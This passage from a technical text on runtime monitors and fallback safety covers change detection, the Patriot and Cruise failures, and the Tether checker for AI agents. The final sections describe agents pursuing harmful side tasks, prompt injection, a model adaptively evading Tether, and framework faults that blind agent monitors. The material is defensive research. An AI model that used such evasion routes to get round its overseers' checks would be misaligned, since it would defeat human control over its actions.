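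Suppose the car on the icing road estimates its available deceleration once a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the deceleration falls from 6 m/s² by 0.05 every second, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A CUSUM for falling values starts to climb after 5 seconds, when the loss exceeds its allowance. If we ignore the scatter of individual readings, it passes its threshold of h = 5 after 15 seconds, with the deceleration at 5.25. If the road ices over ten times more slowly, the alarm takes 82 seconds, but the deceleration has fallen only to 5.59 by then. A proof that holds down to 5 m/s² would therefore cover both cases up to the alarm.

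With h = 5, though, this monitor would raise a false alarm about every 16 minutes of driving, which is too often for passengers to accept. Reducing that to one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 13.2. The alarm for the faster drift then comes after 21 seconds, six seconds later than before, when the deceleration is 4.95. The proof therefore has to cover decelerations somewhat below 5.

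These figures assume that the errors of successive readings are independent, and in a vehicle they often aren't. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next. A CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 200 readings then raises one per 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the earlier ones and feed only the prediction error into the sum.

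Even a well-designed CUSUM limits only the average delay before an alarm. In a single run, noise in the readings can hide a change for longer, and no number of readings guarantees an alarm. A proof that depends on a timely alarm can therefore hold only with high probability, unless the sensor's error has a hard limit.

### Recent results on detection delay

Lorden's criterion limits how often false alarms occur, but an operator may want to limit the probability that a monitor ever raises one. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that this stricter requirement makes detection slower the longer the monitor has been running. If α is the permitted probability and the change happens after t readings, the average delay is at least of order ln(t/α)/D for some values of t between any number and its double. This holds for every detector, even one designed with full knowledge of the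 change. With α = 1%, ln(t/α) is 11.5 for a change after a thousand readings and 18.4 after a million, so the lower bound on the delay is 60% higher.

Normal operation usually covers a range of behaviours. A dry road, for example, may allow braking at anything from 6 to 8 m/s². *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that the evidence D then has to be measured against the normal behaviour closest to the changed one. Brakes that decline from 8 to 6.5 correctly produce no evidence of a fault, because the proof covers 6.5. At 5.9 the proof no longer applies, but each reading is still close to what a normal road would give. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) similarly shows that a detector can find any fixed gap in an average, with a delay that grows only logarithmically as false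 alarms become rarer, but that the delay gets longer as the gap shrinks towards zero.

Some theorems about detection delay assume that the monitor already has information that would make detection almost unnecessary. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a statistical model for estimating the risks of AI systems, proves that the average detection delay for a lasting shift is finite. But the theorem assumes that the monitor has the new rate of drift, and uses it correctly, from the moment of the shift.

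The form of the drift can greatly affect how long a monitor takes to detect it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate. On average, it needed 77 samples to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that started in a small part of the data and spread. It detected the change in 96.2% of trials in each case, so a high detection rate is little evidence that an alarm will come early enough for a fallback. An older method needed only 27 samples in the abrupt case, but it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

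Repeating an ordinary statistical test at every step makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *What Changed?* (2026) compares such testing with a method whose limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the data are checked. In the paper's experiments, that method raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect real changes.

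A check can also miss slow drift when its baseline moves with the score. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs every four hours. One check compares each run's quality score with the average over the past 7 days and warns if it has dropped by 1.5 points. Another compares the 7-day average with the 30-day average and warns at a gap of 1 point. If the score falls by 0.1 points a day, each run is only about 0.35 points below the 7-day average, so the first check gives no warning, but the two averages are about 1.15 points apart, so the second does. If the score falls by 0.05 points a day, the averages are less than 0.6 points apart and neither score check ever gives a warning, although the score loses 1.5 points a month.

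A formal proof helps here because it supplies a fixed reference. The car's assumed deceleration stays at 6 m/s² however the brakes performed last month, so engineers should compare the readings with that figure, not a recent average.

Sometimes no measurement of the damage arrives in time. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that used only the data, without the true answers, gave no reliable signal. A monitor that received the true answers without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the answers arrived a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended, at about 34 days. The paper describes a one-year delay as the most realistic for its subject, mental-health outcomes.

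In a physical system, a monitor can sometimes detect slow drift before it causes visible instability. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) adds a slowly growing error to the motion sensors of a flying vehicle. Its monitor tracks a measure of the control system's stability, and it raised an alarm 6.8 seconds on average before the flight became visibly unstable, while conventional monitors raised no alarm. Whether 6.8 seconds is enough depends on the fallback, and a vehicle can leave the region it can recover from before the instability is visible.

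A monitor's behaviour after a fault also matters, because it may determine when the advanced controller regains control. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) reports testing a monitor on sequences built from wine measurements, in which quality drops for 50 readings and then recovers. The monitor needed 16.6 readings on average to detect the drop but only 1.6 to detect the recovery. A Simplex system using such a monitor would need an extra delay before switching back, since a brief run of good readings could end the alarm.

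### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a clock error that had built up over 100 hours. Nobody had formally proved anything about the Patriot's software, but its designers had made an assumption about its use that works like an environment assumption. According to the report, they had designed the system to defend Europe against aircraft, to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one location.

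When the radar detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where to look next. The radar then processes only what it finds inside that area, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary can't represent 0.1 exactly, so the computer truncated it to fit its 24-bit registers, which made it too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock was off by 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

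Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so an equal clock error in both times would have cancelled. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* why the errors were unequal. When the Army adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate conversion of the clock time, but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left almost the whole error in the result.

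GAO calculated the effect for different operating times.

| Hours of operation | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO also gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 m/s, which would make the last shift 575 metres but doesn't affect the conclusion. The system loses its target when the gate has shifted by half its width. GAO says this happens after about 20 hours, when the shift in the table is 137 metres. After 100 hours the gate was off by about five times that distance.

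No check on neighbouring values would have found this error, because each clock tick added about a ten-millionth of a second to it, far less than any sensible tolerance.

On 11 February the Army received data from recorders attached to Israel's batteries, showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours of continuous operation. American commanders had decided against using such recorders because they feared that the devices could shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it lost its targets.

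On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not specify how long a run had to be. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it had started at about the time of this message or earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

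A counter of operating hours would have been enough to catch the drift. The clock error is hard to measure directly, but it depends only on how long the system has been running, which the computer was already counting. An alarm after 8 hours would have gone off while the target was still inside the range gate, leaving the crew about 12 more hours to respond. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, and the crew could have chosen a quiet moment for it. A restart every 8 hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time.

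The counter would also have worked before anyone had found the rounding error, because it checks the designers' assumption that the system runs only for short periods. A threshold of "a few hours" comes from the design and is safe, but an engineer who wanted to allow the longest safe run would have needed the Israeli data or an analysis of the software.

Even a freshly restarted battery, with an accurate clock, might have fired and missed the missile that hit the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

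## The robotaxi whose pull-over manoeuvre injured a pedestrian

A restart at a quiet moment would have cleared the Patriot's clock error without harming anyone, but a safe response is harder to find on a public road. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its lane. The taxi stopped, then began a pull-over manoeuvre that its designers had intended to reduce risk, and dragged her about 6 metres.

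The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

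### From the first impact to the final stop

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. Times in the table are measured from the moment the taxi touched her.

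| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane while the taxi is about 6.5 metres from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
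| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Exponent doubts that the taxi could have avoided hitting her, but it also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the taxi's impact would have been enough. The Nissan had struck her in view of the taxi's cameras two seconds before that point. The pull-over is a separate matter because it began after the taxi had stopped.

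### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it where it was. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed.

The software located the impact using the last position where it had tracked the pedestrian. She was lying so close to the car that its body hid her from the lidar sensors, except for a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. As a result, the car pulled over to stop in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

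The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. Exponent names the wrong classification as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. By this account, if the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still and the wrong classification would have gone unnoticed.

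In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed how the software classified collisions. The company says that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not told it about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, regulators a video of the whole event without pointing out the dragging, and that poor connections had probably kept some of them from seeing it. Koopman thinks this did more than the crash itself to end the company's operations. Cruise reported that its chief executive and several other leaders had left. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased business operations.

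### What pulling over took for granted

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over lowers the risk that another vehicle runs into the stopped car. In this case, it seemed safe on the assumption that nobody was in the car's path or underneath it.

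Several measurements contradicted that assumption.

- The software had tracked the pedestrian up to the Nissan's impact and then lost her, a few metres from the taxi.
- The wheel that ran over her set off the anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after contact.
- A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop, and the software briefly detected them.
- A front wheel slipped because her body resisted the car's movement.

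The violation was therefore observable, and the first three signals were available before the car moved off. The camera images are stronger evidence than the anti-lock signal, which hard braking can also cause. The software never classified or tracked the legs, so it did not plan around a person. It chose the pull-over from the tracking data at the moment of impact and did not change that choice when later evidence arrived.

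The slipping wheel did end the manoeuvre, but through a separate monitor that checked whether the car could still drive accurately. This monitor classified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction and raised an alarm four seconds after the car had started to move. Koopman notes that the alarm required a gradual stop, which fits the three seconds the car took to halt. Without the alarm, the taxi might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (30 metres).

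Recovery was possible during the first stop because the car only had to stay there, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one later described seeing the pedestrian on its bonnet. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the operators. He suspects that the designers were reacting to public criticism of stopped robotaxis that had blocked streets earlier.

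Cruise also had little evidence about how its vehicles would behave after a pedestrian collision. NHTSA's review of the company's data found five collisions with pedestrians, three of them with injuries. Quinn Emanuel had called this crash the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By either count, normal driving had hardly tested the post-collision software. Fallbacks run rarely, so a long record of safe driving can provide little evidence that they work.

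### What carries over to a proven fallback

The case is evidence of how a fallback can go wrong, but it doesn't show that a proof failed, because the taxi was not a formally verified Simplex system. Cruise had not proved that pulling over was safe when started from any state in a defined recoverable region, and no verified decision module chose the manoeuvre.

A proof might not have helped. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, and the software responded to a side impact as its designers had specified. Suppose engineers had modelled the car, the road and the obstacles around the car, but not the possibility of a person underneath. Pulling over to a clear kerb would be safe in that model, and a theorem prover would confirm it. The plan checker of Mehmood and colleagues would simulate the manoeuvre, find the path clear and accept the plan.

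The proof of the braking car's fallback relied on the same assumption that failed on ice, and no other manoeuvre would have saved the car. The taxi had a better option, which was to stay still.

Staying still protects someone under the car, but it endangers people if the car is on a railway crossing or in the way of a fire engine. A stop that is harmless for a minute can also become harmful if the car blocks a junction for an hour. To prove that a stop is safe, engineers therefore have to make assumptions about what surrounds the car and how long it will stand there.

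### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, so some cars waited and added to the congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) adds that Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment.

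GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out and the robotaxis froze"), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, gives figures from later public hearings. It reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Some cars may have stopped several times, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, so between about 60 and 1,000 cars were affected.

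Axios also reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks. If some cars lost their connection, adding remote workers would not have helped them. Waymo publicly attributed the problem to the backlog, and it has the records that could distinguish that cause from lost connections.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours on a normal day, and ten operators each answer one request a minute. The operators receive 100 requests an hour and could answer 600. In a power cut, each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and sends a request at one signal in ten. With all the cars moving, that makes 1,200 requests an hour, so a queue forms. The queue stops growing once 500 cars are standing still, because the other 500 send only 600 requests an hour, which the operators can answer. Each car then waits 50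 minutes. Twenty operators could keep up during the power cut, but a normal day has enough work for fewer than two.

Asking for help is a sensible fallback for a single car, but it assumes that help comes quickly, which is true only if few other cars need it at the same time. As with the frozen vanes, a common cause made that assumption false. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies technology law, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that such a jam may be difficult to clear if operators treat each car as independent. In a proof about a single car, the other cars are part of the environment, so when all the cars run the same fallback, that environment changes as soon as the fallback starts.

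City staff and Waymo ended the jam by directing the cars as a fleet. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. It then had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Pulling over was the right manoeuvre here, although it had injured the pedestrian in 2023.

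Two later incidents show other limits of waiting. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm, and the company suspended its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

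### Several fallbacks and what they cost

One remedy is to give the car several fallbacks and choose between them based on context. Waymo moved toward this with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. Exponent lists the graded responses to malfunctions that Cruise's cars already had.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
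| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return to base |
| 3 | Degraded performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Slow down gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stop quickly in the lane |

This scale ranks the car's remaining abilities and mostly ignores its surroundings. A car can have a person underneath it, or be one of hundreds at dark traffic lights, without having any malfunction.

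The second remedy is to monitor the fallback's own assumptions. Koopman's rule is that after a collision, the car must not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car. A monitor for this rule would keep the car still while its verdict was "undecided". It could also stop the car at the first unexplained wheel slip during a pull-over, though potholes and kerbs would then cause needless stops.

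Both remedies add parts that need their own proof. Let Aᵢ be the set of situations in which fallback i is safe, and Mᵢ the set in which the software chooses it. The design is safe if

- Mᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ for every fallback, and
- the sets Mᵢ together cover every situation in which an alarm can occur.

Adding a fallback makes it easier to cover every situation, but it also adds a set Mᵢ that might include a case outside Aᵢ. With five fallbacks, engineers must prove each one safe, verify the rule for choosing among them, and verify up to 20 kinds of handover if the car may switch between any two. The Simplex architecture was attractive because engineers had to verify only one simple controller and one simple switch.

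The Cruise crash supports this objection. The software already included the right response, an emergency stop, but the car pulled over instead. If staying still had been the only response to a collision, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian, although stopped cars would have blocked lanes more often. Suppose that a person is under the car in 10 of every 1,000 collisions, and that the software detects nine of the ten. Pulling over whenever it detects nobody would then drag one person per 1,000 collisions. Always staying still would prevent that, but would leave a car in the road 991 more times.

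The risk of adding another fallback depends on how reliably the car can measure the condition for choosing it. Wang and colleagues give their pendulum several fallbacks at little risk, because the system calculates which one to use from the measured position and speed. On a street, the choice may depend on whether someone is lying where the car's sensors cannot detect them.

For collisions, Koopman's rule therefore seems the better remedy. The car doesn't need to classify the impact reliably, because it stays still by default until a remote worker has looked. But the rule depends on the same kind of remote help that was overloaded during the power cut. Collisions are normally rare enough for operators to answer them first, but in an earthquake many cars could need that help within the same minute. Koopman told reporters after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis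 can handle an earthquake.

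## AI agents behind a verified policy checker

Waymo's remote workers fell behind when a power cut multiplied the requests from its cars. People who supervise AI agents can fall behind even on an ordinary day. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and using other software. A long task can involve more commands than anyone wants to approve by hand, so several research groups want a verified program to approve them instead.

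### A proof against a model of the world

The most ambitious design is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and others proposed in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system's outputs meet the specification in the model, and only outputs that pass take effect. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has supported work on this architecture through its Safeguarded AI programme.

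*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by a co-author of the position paper, says a monitor should compare what the deployed system observes with what the world model predicts. If the two disagree in a way that might affect safety, the operators' infrastructure disables the advanced AI system or hands control to a trustworthy backup. The position paper suggests that operators could deploy the system for a fixed period, then shut down operations or move to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it for another. The reply also recommends the Black-Box Simplex design, because it requires the verifier to look only a few steps ahead.

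The monitor and the handover work much as in the Simplex architecture, but the proposal barely describes the backup. A drone can land, but it's much less clear what a conservative policy would be for an AI system that runs a company's purchasing. Engineers would also have to prove that policy safe in some model. If the observations have just contradicted that same model, the proof no longer shows that the backup is safe, as with the car that brakes on ice.

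Most critics focus on the world model, doubting that anyone can describe an open environment, such as a city or the internet, well enough to prove anything useful about it. Defenders agree that no model is perfect but argue that it doesn't have to be. A model can leave a quantity open and claim only a bound, for example that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof that relies only on this bound holds whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything the real system can do and possibly more.

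The reply gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulator. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has a certified bound on the error of this approximation. The reply suggests that a monitor could detect deviations and switch to a backup controller, but without such a bound the switch is only a best effort, as in the water tank example.

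Bounds like these are plausible for temperatures and springs but much harder to find for people. One commenter on the reply asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which a person may respond to an email in any way is sound, but hardly any email can be proved safe in it. Assuming that people respond only sensibly would allow many proofs, but the assumption is false. AI tools may make modelling faster, as predicted in the reply, but that doesn't remove this trade-off.

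Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, supports runtime monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a proof is about a model, the model still has to be checked. His remark does expose a limit of monitoring, because a monitor can compare observations only with quantities in the model and so cannot protect against whatever the modellers left out.

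The reply claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and points out that every safety method rests on assumptions, which in this one are at least written down. Having them written down helps anyone who has to build the monitor.

### A smaller world of files and labels

A checker for a coding agent can work with a far smaller model. The model in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) covers only files, network addresses and the agent's privileges.

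In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory file but must not send it to an outside website. The agent may upload harmless status reports to the same site. It runs three commands.

1. It uploads the file *report.txt*, which contains a harmless report.
2. It copies the inventory over *report.txt*.
3. It uploads *report.txt* again.

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that examines one command at a time must treat them alike. Tether allows the first and denies the third because it tracks where each file's contents came from.

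It does this with labels, which in the researchers' policy have a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). Every file and network address has a label. The agent's *context*, the text the language model has received so far, also has one, because anything the agent has read may reappear in what it writes. Tether describes all behaviour with eleven abstract actions, each of which updates the labels in a fixed way. The table shows the main ones, slightly simplified.

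| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The context takes the higher of its own label and the file's |
| Copy one file to another | The new file takes the source's label |
| Combine several files | The result takes the highest label among them |
| Write from the context | The file's label rises at least to the context's |
| Upload a file or send data | No change |

A policy is a list of rules about these actions. The example's rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. After the second command, the report has the inventory's label, Sensitive, so the rule denies the upload. Tether denies an action if any matching rule denies it, even if other rules allow it. A policy can also *require* another policy, in which case both must allow the action.

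Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon that searches a log of past events. A Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory. If the agent copies the copy, a second rule is necessary, and so on. With m ways of copying a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, which is 120 for three ways and four copies. A single rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block harmless files. Labels avoid both problems because each copy passes its label on.

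### What the proofs cover

Tether's rules are written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The checker runs the same definition that the proofs are about, so at this level the proof covers everything the checker accepts, as it did for the water tank.

Some theorems hold for every policy. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. Others are about the 24-rule policy the team used in its tests. The team proved seven properties of this policy for action sequences of any length, including that Secret data never enters the agent's context. The core of that proof is the invariant that the context's confidentiality level is at most Sensitive.

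1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
2. Only two actions can raise the context's label, reading a file and receiving a reply from the network. Both replace it with the higher of the old label and the source's.
3. The policy denies both actions if the source is Secret.
4. The higher of two levels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so the invariant still holds after every permitted action. A denied action changes nothing.

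The theorem also covers an agent that first copies the secret file under another name, since the label moves with the data.

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs or, where a property was false, to look for a counterexample. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a faulty proof cannot certify a bad policy. The remaining risk is that someone states the wrong property.

### How a command becomes a list of actions

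The theorems are about sequences of abstract actions, but an agent issues commands, and the text of a command such as "run this script" may reveal little about its effects. Tether therefore runs each command in isolation first and observes what it does.

1. A component called Isolate gives the command a disposable layer over the file system. The command can change files there, but the real ones stay as they were.
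2. A tracer records the command's system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open, read or write files or to use the network.
3. A local proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, holds each network request.
4. Isolate translates the record into abstract actions, and the checker compares them with the policy.
5. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows everything up to that point.

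The translation is deliberately cautious. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, Isolate treats B as containing data from A, even if it doesn't. It treats a write after reading one file as a copy of that file, and a write after reading several as a combination of them.

Tether does well on the third and fourth questions. It decides on a command before the real files change, and its fallback is to refuse the command, which needs nothing from the outside world. A refusal can still do harm. If the agent has stopped a service to update it and Tether denies the next step, the service stays down. The theorem about denied actions covers the labels and doesn't rule this out. Tether also can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded, even if it rejects a later part of the same command.

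### Tests against recorded and adaptive attacks

Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may choose every command the agent runs, either directly or through *prompt injection* (planting instructions in text that the agent will read). They also assume that the attacker knows the policy but cannot alter the checker or escape the isolation.

The team replayed recorded runs from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary software task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The team kept the 344 harmful and 1,590 ordinary runs that they could replay completely and in which Tether could model every action. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a second language model reviews commands.

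| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Ordinary runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. This is good evidence that observing a command's effects is better than judging its text. But the advantage was uneven. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only 2 of 145 harmful runs and stopped 1.7% of ordinary runs, compared with 5.0% for Tether.

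Tether's perfect score applies only to runs that fit its model. The policy also had an advantage, because a language model drafted it and then repeatedly revised it based on its results on benchmark runs, until it no longer blocked too many ordinary ones. Sistla and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for ordinary tasks from outside the two collections, where it could well be higher.

Of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for and 7 involved undeclared websites. The researchers reasonably regard these denials as correct. In the other 17, a command such as a search through all files opened a secret file, and Tether had to assume that the agent had read it. If only one run in 1,000 is an attack, even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% means about 47 needless stops for every attack.

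In the last experiment, a language model tried to get around Tether in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. It succeeded in 40% of the attempts against the first version and in none against the third. The experiment and earlier automated tests exposed bugs in Isolate, which the theorems did not cover. For example, Isolate failed to track hard links, which give one file a second name. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in distributed systems, where the bugs were at the unverified boundaries.

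### What Tether's proofs take for granted

The guarantee reaches the real computer only if several environment assumptions hold.

- *Every relevant effect reaches the checker.* Tether doesn't trace programs that keep running in the background after a command ends, and it has no model of what happens inside a database. It can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated websites in its tests.
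- *Isolate translates the effects correctly.* The team tested this by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones. No proof covers it.
- *The initial labels are right.* Any file that matches no labelling rule starts as Public and Trusted. If someone saved a customer list under an unexpected name, Tether would let the agent upload it.
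- *The policy forbids the harms that matter.* The seven theorems are only as good as the seven properties.
- *The supporting software works.* This includes the operating system's core, the tracer, the proxy and Lean's own compiler.

A stricter policy can protect the first assumption by forbidding all background programs and database connections. Among the runs outside Tether's model that the team could still replay, this policy would stop a further 36.3% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. But many honest tasks need a database, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the stricter policy.

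The fourth assumption has a limit that a better tracer cannot remove. If an agent is allowed to edit a program's source code, an honest repair and a deliberately added flaw can produce exactly the same abstract actions, so the checker must give both the same verdict. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% and 22.1% of the remaining runs in the two collections require a judgement about content. They suggest adding a language model to make that judgement, but the guarantee would then depend on the model being right.

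### Monitors that run without the information they need

An assumption that holds at installation can fail after an update. Agents usually run inside a *framework*, a software package that passes messages between the language model, its tools and any safety checks. Developers change these packages often. A new version might put the details of a tool call in a new field while the monitor still reads the old one. The monitor would then run without seeing those details and report no problem.

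*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) collects 18 repairs of this kind of fault from 11 projects. Liao searched public bug reports and code changes, including 195 promising references, and tested each candidate by placing a *canary*, a harmless marker such as a forbidden tool name, only in the part of the software that the repair changed. A case counted only if the version before the repair missed the canary, the repaired version caught it, and there was evidence that the developers had intended the monitor to catch it. Liao excluded versions that crashed or blocked everything, since those faults are easy to notice.

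In one case, a pattern search in NeMo Guardrails, a package of safety checks for language models, correctly detected forbidden text. The framework didn't use that result when deciding whether to block the text, so the text went through, and a better detector would not have stopped it.

| Where the information got lost | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| In a part of the record that the monitor doesn't use | A forbidden tool call sat inside a message, but only the outer message had the mark that the monitor required | 5 |
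| Between the detector and the decision | The match in NeMo Guardrails | 5 |
| Between two descriptions of one event | The monitor relied on a harmless text field while a separate field held the real tool call | 4 |
| In a new kind of input | The monitor checked text messages but not images | 4 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected an enforcement step, such as blocking text or pausing for a person's approval. The other four weakened the evidence available to a later check or to a log. Liao examined five cases more closely and found that ordinary functional tests passed even on the faulty versions.

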